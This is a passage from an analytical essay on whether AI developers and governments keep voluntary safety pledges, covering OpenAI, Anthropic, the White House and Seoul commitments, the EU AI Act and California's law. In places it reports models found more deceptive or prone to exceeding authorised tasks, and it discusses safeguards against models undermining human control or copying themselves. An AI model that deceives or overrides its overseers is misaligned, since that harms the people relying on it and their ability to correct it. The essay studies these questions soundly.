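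In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished product it had planned to release in October, even though competitors were ready to take its customers. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal found that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

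The case is a limited model for other promises. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay set it back by weeks. The company had commercial reasons for caution, because businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided what to do about the result. Since April 2025, its safety framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI did not use this clause in September 2026, but it resembles Anthropic's reasoning for withdrawing its promise to pause.

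### Why some promises held

| Promise | Clear test? | Cost of keeping it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no weapons | Partly | A growing market, for good | Deleted after nearly seven years |
| OpenAI: no military use | Yes | The same market | Narrowed to a ban on weapons and harm |
| Anthropic: third-level safeguards | Mostly | Moderate | Kept, after a narrowing |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards lag | No, for the highest levels | Possibly the company's position in the race | Replaced |
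| OpenAI: no release below its alignment standard | Unclear to outsiders | Weeks of delay | Kept in September 2026 |

Cost is the explanation that best fits these outcomes. The clearest comparison is within Anthropic, where the company and the policy were the same. It built the third-level safeguards at what it calls reasonable cost, but abandoned its binding promise about higher levels when it expected those safeguards to be far more expensive or impossible. How long the cost lasts also matters. OpenAI could resume its business once a model passed its tests, whereas Google would have had to refuse military customers every year, while the work they offered became more valuable. However, five promises from three companies are too few to separate the effect of cost from other factors. For example, Anthropic had also defined the cheaper level in much more detail.

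Precise wording does surprisingly little to protect a promise. OpenAI removed its exclusion of "military and warfare", the clearest exclusion of all. A company can leave a vague promise in place by interpreting it generously, but it has to delete or amend a precise one, and journalists notice the change. Precision also helps outsiders argue about the facts. METR could dispute Anthropic's August sentence only because Anthropic had committed to a number.

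Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The people who must keep the promise can therefore start the process of changing it, but because they are named, critics know whom to question. When METR's assessment came out, the scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, replied publicly that many of its conclusions matched his own, and conceded that the company's redactions made its work harder to check.

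Anthropic's redactions to an outside review show how much such a check depends on the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This reason is respectable, since faster competitors are part of the danger, but it is also convenient for Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of having the report at all. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's oversight trust has been able to request an outside review since April 2026 but had not done so by the August report. METR still made a difference by telling the public that Anthropic's private doubts were greater than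 its published ones, though it could not make the company act on them.

Google made its promise under staff pressure, but that pressure did not keep the promise in place. More than 4,000 people signed the petition against one specific contract, whereas the clause the company removed in 2025 was general and not tied to any project. Employees may have more influence where they can compare what their company publishes with what it knows. Under version 3.0, Anthropic shared complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. In July 2026 it limited the complete reports to a group of at least 200 and gave the rest minimally redacted copies, because some of the information had become too sensitive to share widely.

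## Did companies keep the joint pledges they made to governments?

Since 2023 the largest AI developers have made several joint pledges to governments. A company can't rewrite a joint pledge alone, as it can its own principles, so it has to keep the pledge, interpret it loosely or ignore it. Researchers have checked in some detail whether companies kept two of these pledges, the commitments made to the White House in 2023 and those made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

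### What companies promised the White House

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024, when the White House (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the companies' promises under safety, security and trust. Under safety, companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming") and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. Under security, they promised to protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained system, which a thief could copy) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. Under trust, they promised to help people recognise AI-generated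 sound and images, report publicly on what models can and can't do, prioritise research on harms such as discrimination, and use AI against problems such as cancer and climate change.

Officials wanted both public trust and limits on companies. They wrote that companies must "earn the people's trust" and that red-teaming was essential for "ensuring public confidence in AI". They also called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulation on the same issues took effect.

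Under the commitments, companies were to examine whether their models could make biological or chemical weapons easier to build, find weaknesses in software, control physical systems, or copy themselves. A document meant only to calm the public would probably not have included a risk as alarming as self-copying.

The omissions are more familiar. The commitments mention climate change only as a problem that AI will help solve, not as one that data centres might worsen. They include training for workers to "prosper from the benefits of AI", but don't mention those who lose their jobs. They also don't address the power that AI might give to the companies signing them, or the use of copyrighted work to train models.

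Companies promised to test their models but not to act on the results, which is the most important gap in the pledges. A company could find that its model could help someone make a weapon, publish the finding, release the model anyway, and still have kept its promise on red-teaming. The promises about particular models also covered only models more powerful than any then available, which exempted every product already on sale. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

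Little is known about how the two sides negotiated the text. Fortune (2023) reported that the Biden administration had brokered it, and that the companies accepted some outside oversight without settling who would audit them or hold them accountable. In his remarks that day (White House, 2023), Biden said that Vice President Harris had met civil society leaders to hear their concerns. The Blaze relays an NBC News report in which aides credited Barack Obama with laying the groundwork for companies to accept testing before release. None of these accounts covers who asked for which sentence, so we cannot tell whether the missing risks were ever in a draft.

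### How the companies scored

The fullest assessment is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each tied to a phrase in the original text. A company received a point for an item if its public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the item required. Two researchers each scored all 16 companies independently. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

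The average company scored about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

| Heading | Promise | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Red-team models | 35% |
| Safety | Share information about risks | 53% |
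| Security | Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |
| Security | Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Trust | Make AI-generated sound and images recognisable | 92% |
| Trust | Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Trust | Research societal risks | 55% |
| Trust | Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |

The pledge on model weights ranks last under either of the two figures Wang and colleagues give for it. The figures differ because Palantir gets no points in their text but all three in their tables.

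The average score of 92% on the promise to make AI content recognisable overstates compliance, because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images and received the points automatically. The other eight still averaged 84%, the best result for any promise. Six of those eight help to steer the industry body that sets the technical standard for labelling such content, so they had already invested in a solution.

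The study's main limit is that it can score only what companies disclose. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to disclose how they kept their pledges. A zero may therefore mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work and didn't publish it. On red-teaming, for example, Cohere and Stability AI received credit for having outsiders attack their models but none for doing so themselves. It would be odd for a company to pay outsiders to look for flaws and never look itself, so both companies probably did internal tests and didn't publish them.

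Companies have the strongest case for silence on security, because describing their defences in detail helps thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that at least one company disclosed something on every item about model weights.

The scores can also be too generous, because a point shows only that a practice exists, not that it works. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming. Yet Transformer's first-anniversary article, *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI also got full marks for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, though Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that its bounty programme excluded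 problems with its models. He said the commitment was so vague that the programme arguably complied anyway.

The study also can't show that the pledge changed anything. Companies were red-teaming models before July 2023, and a company that would have done everything on the list anyway gets the same score as one that changed its practices to comply.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies made a more demanding promise to the British and South Korean governments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company would publish a safety framework that set thresholds for intolerable risk and explained how the company would keep risks below them. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't do so. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report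 2025* (2025) dates to 10 February 2025.

This pledge filled the largest gap in the White House text by tying a test result to a decision. It also set a date by which outsiders could expect a published document. But each company would choose its own thresholds, and the companies agreed to no outside inspector or penalty. They promised only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders would be involved in checking their compliance.

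Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. Twelve of them have published a framework. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the other eight are 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, IBM, which only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The count was still twelve in September 2026.

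Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), which monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original sixteen had not fully kept the promise. It counted Meta and xAI among them, although METR lists both as having published frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. They were more concerned that many commitments are too vague for anyone to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

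Even where the wording is clear, outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its framework, as *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observes. The paper proposes that companies hire independent reviewers. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to do so.

One Seoul promise is easier to check. The companies accepted that their approaches might change, but promised to be transparent about changes and give their reasons. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares every public version of the twelve frameworks with the one before it, commitment by commitment. For each significant change, it examines whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

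Companies did not specifically describe 64% of their significant changes. In about half of those cases they mentioned the general subject, but for 30% of all significant changes they mentioned nothing. Companies also replaced nine files with altered text under the same web address or version label, so two people could hold different documents with the same name. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons since version 2.2 of its policy, while xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions.

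Three quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. This figure is probably somewhat high, because he counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. An AI system did the first round of coding, and no second person independently checked his decisions. But even after a substantial correction, more changes would have weakened commitments than strengthened them.

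Not every unannounced change breaks the Seoul promise, since a company can explain a revision in general terms without listing every edit. The clause on halting is a harder case because it has no exception for what competitors do, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both since added such an exception to their own frameworks. They can reply that they announced these changes and gave reasons, as the pledge allowed. If so, the transparency clause lets a company withdraw from the most important promise in the text as long as it does so openly.

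### Hiroshima and New Delhi

The G7 governments agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, through talks known as the Hiroshima process. Companies had signed the White House commitments, but they didn't sign this code. Instead, they could describe how they followed its 11 actions in a questionnaire that the OECD launched in February 2025. At the launch, thirteen companies committed to taking part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Meta and xAI were not among them.

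The first round of reporting produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. More than 50 companies have since pledged to report, as IT-Online notes, and the OECD has widened the scheme beyond the developers of large models. That is good participation for a voluntary scheme, but participation is a poor measure of compliance. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* stresses that the OECD doesn't endorse or certify the companies it lists. EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* says the OECD's analysis of the first reports found that many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" for managing risk. The organisations supplied the descriptions themselves, so a favourable finding was likely.

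At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, companies made two more promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to produce evidence about how people use AI, to help governments make policy (Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* gives the wording). They also promised to improve how developers evaluate systems in different languages and cultures. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Indian developers among the signatories.

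Fortune (2026) called these "a pair of safety commitments", which overstates what they promise. The second could improve safety, because a model that refuses dangerous requests in English but not in Hindi is a hazard. But neither requires a company to hold back a product, and together they require far less than the Seoul text did. Nobody appears to have scored companies yet on whether they kept these promises.

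### Visible promises and hidden ones

If companies made these pledges mainly to win public trust, we would expect them to have kept the promises people can see more often than the costly internal ones. Scores on the White House pledges seem to confirm this. Adding up the item scores in the tables by heading gives companies 64% of the available points for trust, 46% for safety and 28% for security.

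But the comparison is unfair, because work that outsiders cannot see scores badly even when a company does it. The trust score also includes the promise to label AI content, for which half of the companies received their points automatically. Without that promise, the score falls to 55%. A better test groups the items by whether outsiders would notice a company keeping the promise.

| Promise | Would outsiders notice? | Companies credited, out of 16 |
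|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | Yes | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | Yes | 15 |
| Report on societal risks | Yes | 7 |
| Report safety evaluations | Yes | 5 |
| Help citizens understand AI | Yes | 0 |
| Share risk information with other companies | Only if told | 9 |
| Red-team models internally | Only if told | 7 |
| Share non-public information with governments | Only if told | 2 |
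| Empower trust and safety teams | Only if told | 2 |

The visible promises range from kept by every company to kept by none, so visibility explains little about which promises were kept. The disclosure limit can't explain the low scores among them either, because a company that promises to publish its safety evaluations and doesn't has not kept the promise, unless it had no model covered by the commitment.

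Commercial convenience fits these items better than a wish to reassure the public. Reporting what a model can do advertises it, and Wang and colleagues note that the market rewards this. Publishing safety evaluations can embarrass a company and give its critics material. A company that badly wanted to reassure people would still have reason to publish its good results and to explain the technology to citizens, which a large company can do at little expense. Strict scoring of a vague promise may partly explain the zero for helping citizens, but the lack of published safety evaluations from eleven companies is harder to attribute to scoring.

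Eight of the twenty signatories to the Seoul commitments didn't publish a framework. This also fits the prediction badly, because a framework is a highly visible promise and takes far less work to write than to follow.

On promises about work the public can't see, a company that neglected its security gets the same zero as one that maintained its security but kept quiet about it. Only someone with access to the company could tell the two apart, such as the independent reviewers that Anthropic and G42 promised to hire.

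The best evidence that companies manage appearances comes from revisions to their frameworks, because both versions are public and can be compared without knowing about hidden conduct. Zhu found that companies failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Weakening changes went unidentified more often in seven of the eight revisions he could compare. If staff were just forgetting to record changes, they should have missed both kinds about equally often. But companies also failed to identify about half of their improvements, which is hard to explain if their main aim was to impress the public.

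## What changes when the words carry legal force?

Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that most governments have answered the risks of AI with guidelines and recommendations, while the European Union chose binding rules. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act prohibits a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones such as hiring software, and requires disclosure for some others. Most remaining systems face no new duties.

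The Act's purpose is close to that of the expert group's 2019 guidelines. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) describe the Act's aim as promoting AI innovation and uptake while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. European lawmakers therefore still wanted people to accept AI when they wrote prohibitions backed by fines.

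### Which concerns of 2019 became prohibitions

A text written largely to promote AI can evidently still call for a ban. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* summarises the experts' June 2019 advice to governments, which ALLAI's founders helped to write, and lists a ban on mass scoring of individuals first among 15 highlights. Access Now complained that the experts' overriding aim was to spread AI as fast as possible, but it praised this proposal.

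The prohibitions are in Article 5 of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. The original eight have applied since 2 February 2025.

| Concern in 2019 | What the Act does | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | Bans scores that lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting | Proportionate use of a score in the setting the data came from |
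| Identifying people | Bans live biometric identification by police in public places, with three exceptions; bans building face databases by untargeted scraping | Police use under an exception; private use that data protection law permits |
| Covert AI | Bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm; requires disclosure | Manipulation that does less harm |
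| Autonomous weapons | Excludes military systems | Whatever other laws permit |
| Long-term risks | Requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" | Building such models |

The rule on scoring is weaker than the sentence the experts deleted, which would have banned all systematic scoring of citizens by governments. Under the Act, a city may not refuse a family a nursery place because the parents return library books late. A tax office may still use people's tax records to decide whom to audit, if the treatment is proportionate. But the rule also binds companies, because lawmakers widened the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had covered only public authorities.

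Police may use live facial recognition to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious cases. They need approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without it, but must request it within 24 hours and delete everything if it is refused. These exceptions apply only in countries that pass a law to use them, and the full ban applies elsewhere. The ban does not cover a shopping centre that scans its customers' faces, though data protection law may forbid it.

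Lawmakers also addressed the danger of manipulation, which the experts had cut from their passage on covert AI. Manipulation is now the first practice on the Act's list.

*Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (García Majado, 2025) describes the prohibited practices as those that nobody can use without putting fundamental rights and EU values at risk. But lawmakers attached a harm threshold, a test of justification or an exception to seven of the original eight prohibitions. The ban on scraping facial images has none of these but covers only "untargeted" scraping. *Prohibited practices*, by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, adds that authorities must assess each case individually. On the 0-to-3 scale applied to the earlier drafts, most of Article 5 therefore scores 2. Companies still have more reason to fear it than the flat prohibition in the 2018 draft, because a breach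 can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Lawmakers left autonomous weapons out of the law. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh had noticed the same gap in the Commission's 2020 White Paper. In Tagesspiegel Background, they recalled that the European Parliament had voted 566 to 47 for negotiations on a treaty banning such weapons, and asked whether the arms industry had intervened, but gave no evidence that it had. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, which is a good reason to exclude weapons from a law about selling AI products but a weaker reason for the Commission to ignore the treaty Parliament wanted.

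Other prohibitions in the Act go beyond the concerns of 2019. The Act bans software that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime, and software that infers religion or sexual orientation from biometric data. It also bans inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In 2018 the expert group (AI HLEG) had mentioned lie detection and personality assessment from facial expressions, but only as examples under the heading of identification.

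### What remained voluntary

The guidelines also influenced the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Stix traces the Commission's first plan for those rules to the experts' seven requirements. Several of these have obvious successors in the Act, such as its articles on human oversight, transparency, data governance and robustness. Environmental well-being has no such article, and the Act leaves the environmental effects of high-risk systems mainly to voluntary codes of conduct.

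In the Act's preamble, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27* calls the guidelines' seven principles "non-binding", says that developers should apply them "when possible", and recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes. The Act therefore turned some of the experts' principles into duties and confirmed that the rest had no legal force. Binding law also did little for the environment, which writers of voluntary principles had often neglected.

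### A new red line

In 2026 lawmakers amended Article 5 to ban AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Euronews (2026) reports that people had downloaded "nudification" apps more than 705 million times, and that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had generated millions of non-consensual sexual images of women and children. When lawmakers reached a deal on 7 May, they called the ban a moral and legal "red line", the term that had disappeared from the experts' guidelines.

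In a note to national delegations, the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states' governments, reported that negotiators had agreed the prohibitions "should be framed narrowly" to avoid catching harmless systems. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company may not sell a system intended to make such images. It also may not sell a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the company has not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent this. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or make it sufficiently unlikely.

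This duty is qualified for makers of general tools so that one person who defeats a good filter can't make the whole product illegal. Lawmakers gave examples of adequate measures, such as cleaning training data, training models to refuse, and filtering outputs. They also clarified that the ban on non-consensual images doesn't cover cartoons, medical images or images made with explicit consent. An artist or a hospital can therefore predict fairly well whether the rule applies, which nobody could do with a principle like "systems should respect human dignity".

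The AI Act's ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It carries the same maximum fine as the older prohibitions (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Lawmakers addressed this danger after it was already notorious, much as earlier drafters of principles had done with biased algorithms and leaked data.

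### Later deadlines and softer duties

The regulation that added these bans also postponed most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those duties were due to apply.

| Duty | Before the amendment | After it |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used on their own, as in hiring or policing | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
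| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must take measures to ensure it | Companies must take measures to support its development |

Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were late in setting up enforcement authorities. Companies can hardly prove that their systems meet unfinished standards. But lawmakers also wrote that the amendments would not reduce the level of protection, which is hard to accept because software that rejects a job applicant in 2027 will not yet have to meet the requirements on human oversight or data quality.

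If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model after that date without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid significant design changes.

Lawmakers cited the burden on smaller companies to justify weakening the duty on staff knowledge, a change the missing standards do not explain. They added that no employer has to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Australia's officials had made a similar change when they replaced "must" with "should", but their principles were voluntary. According to a summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, businesses now run less risk if an individual employee knows too little.

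The amendment strengthened enforcement in other areas. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most capable models, gained sole authority over many systems that a company builds on its own models. It also supervises AI within very large online platforms and search engines. It can request information, inspect premises, impose fines and make a company's promises binding. Lawmakers told the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff, though this instruction is in the preamble, which sets no budget.

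Lawmakers' choices seem to have been driven more by cost than by a wish to reassure the public. They were willing to ban something frightening and to give inspectors more power, but they postponed the duties that would have required many ordinary businesses to document and test their products.

### The Code of Practice

The Act also covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce systemic risks, and a Code of Practice describes how they can do so. Independent experts chosen by the AI Office led the drafting of the Code, and about a thousand participants commented.

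The Code is halfway between a list of principles and a law. Companies don't have to sign it, but those that refuse must still meet the Act's requirements and show how they do so. Lawmakers wrote in the 2026 amendment that such codes have "limited legal effect" and don't create a presumption that a signatory obeys the law. Companies can still rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

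The experts published three drafts before the final version, and the place of discrimination changed considerably.

| Version | Discrimination | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | On the main list of systemic risks | On the main list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | On the main list, but only if large-scale and illegal | On the main list, as loss of human oversight |
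| Third draft, March 2025 | Moved to a second list of risks for companies to consider | On the main list |
| Final Code, July 2025 | An example to consider when looking for further systemic risks | One of four risks every signatory must assess |

The other three risks that signatories must always assess are weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested against the third draft because it made assessing many risks to fundamental rights and democracy largely optional. The final Code partly answers them by requiring signatories to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and its examples include the environment and the concentration of power. A company can still look at discrimination, conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind,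 and skip the assessment, which it cannot do for biological weapons.

If the aim were to build trust, we would expect almost the reverse, since discrimination is a familiar worry and machines that escape human control are much more frightening. The 2019 guidelines had mostly left that subject to a footnote, and the Code made it compulsory.

The wording of the Act offers a better explanation. Lawmakers defined a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A weak model can discriminate as easily as a strong one, but it is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. The experts could reasonably have concluded that discrimination fitted the definition badly. Other parts of the Act also address discrimination by setting requirements on biased data for high-risk hiring and lending systems, though lawmakers later postponed those requirements.

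The legal definition alone can't explain why the experts moved discrimination off the main list in the third draft, because they had kept it there for two drafts under the same Act. The definition also mentions effects on fundamental rights, and one model that thousands of companies use can spread the same bias much further than a weak model with few customers.

Discrimination may have been removed from the text partly because this was convenient for developers. The largest companies already tested their models for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks under their own safety frameworks, while a duty to assess discrimination across every use of a model would have been new and open-ended. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that developers met with the drafters without other participants. Those meetings gave developers an opportunity to influence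 the text, but they are not evidence that developers used it to get discrimination removed.

The Code was demanding enough that some companies refused all or part of it. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole document.

### When a promise becomes a factual claim

American law can apply to a voluntary promise without turning it into a rule. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

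In December 2024 the FTC took action against IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software, alleging that the company lacked evidence for its claim that the software was free of gender and racial bias. IntelliVision agreed to stop making such claims unless competent testing supported them. No law had required it to promise unbiased software, but once it made that promise to customers, the FTC could ask whether it was true.

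The FTC took a similar approach with DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human one. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 in March 2024 for false claims about their use of AI.

These cases involved specific claims about products. A statement like "our systems should be fair" is much harder to challenge as deceptive, because it describes an aspiration. A company that writes "we test every model before release" takes a legal risk that a company writing "we are committed to safety" mostly avoids. Deception law therefore gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague principles, even if its engineers would happily keep precise ones.

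This law also doesn't usually stop a company from openly dropping a promise. Google's deletion of its promise about weapons would be deceptive only if the old promise, or the way Google replaced it, had misled customers about something that mattered to them. The FTC also chooses which cases to pursue, so a promise that one set of officials would enforce may go unenforced under the next. In December 2025, it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's policy of removing burdens on AI innovation.

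### California and the companies' own frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, makes a company's own safety framework enforceable. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Since 1 January 2026, these developers have had to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

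The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model that evades its developer's control. Job losses, discrimination and environmental harm do not count. Like the EU's Code, the law prioritizes the most alarming risks in its duties for developers of advanced models.

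The five parts of a binding norm show how much the law leaves to companies:

| Part | California's rule |
|---|---|
| Addressee | Large developers of very capable models |
| Forbidden act | Failing to publish a framework or to follow it |
| Threshold | Whatever the company sets in its framework |
| Check | Public reports, incident reports to the state, and protected whistleblowers |
| Consequence | Up to $1 million per violation, if the state's attorney general sues |

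A single maximum fine would be at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company the stricter rules cover. The company also writes the standard the state will judge it by. A developer is therefore safer if it promises little, though it may then look worse than its competitors.

The law does address the poorly explained revisions that Zhu found in companies' frameworks. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies can still weaken a promise, but doing so without disclosing it may now break the law. The law also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about how companies follow their frameworks, except for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

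An early dispute shows why the wording matters. In February 2026 The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI treated as having high cybersecurity capability. The group argued that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards its framework required against the model acting deceptively or undermining human control. OpenAI denied any violation. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were required only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it said this one could not.

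OpenAI may well have meant that from the start. But the argument was about a sentence that OpenAI wrote and could have made clear. A court interpreting a statute can usually consult legislators' debates and earlier cases, whereas the best evidence of what a company meant by its own framework comes from the company.

Anthropic responded to the law in December 2025 by issuing a Frontier Compliance Framework for California and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. This separation lets a company set ambitious goals in the voluntary document without risking a fine for missing them, which may encourage bolder promises. It also means readers can't assume that California will enforce a strict promise in the voluntary policy. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause from that policy less than two months after the law took effect, but nothing in its explanation suggests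 that the law was the reason.

It is too early to blame California's law for vaguer company frameworks, especially since OpenAI and Anthropic had begun loosening theirs before the law existed. The case against the law would be stronger if a company replaced a precise promise with a vague one in its legally binding framework but kept following the precise version in practice.

### A voluntary framework with force behind it

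The American government did almost the opposite in 2026. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

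An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that the order's framework is licensing in practice. A developer that has watched the government force a competitor's models off the market has good reason to cooperate, whatever the order calls the arrangement. The framework needs no penalty of its own because the government's power comes from export law.

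In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There may be good reasons to keep some tests secret, since a published list of dangerous capabilities could help people who want to misuse them. But the government could describe its general criteria without revealing the tests. Until it does, outsiders can't tell which risks would make officials hold back a model, or whether they apply the same standard to every company.

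## Do such principles raise public trust or change what developers do?

Most AI principles are not backed by fines or export controls, so any effect they have comes from changing what the public thinks of AI or how developers work. Researchers have measured both, but seldom in a way that isolates the effect of the principles. The longest record of a code written to win back public trust comes from the chemical industry, where researchers have tracked pollution from member and non-member companies for more than twenty years.

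### Trust after years of principles

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, after governments and companies had published hundreds of sets of AI principles. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that only 46% were willing to trust AI systems and 70% believed regulation was needed. According to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*, 43% considered current regulation adequate. People who want regulation may still value voluntary principles. In Australia, which has had government principles since 2019, 65% expected AI to benefit society, but trust was low and people wanted stronger safeguards.

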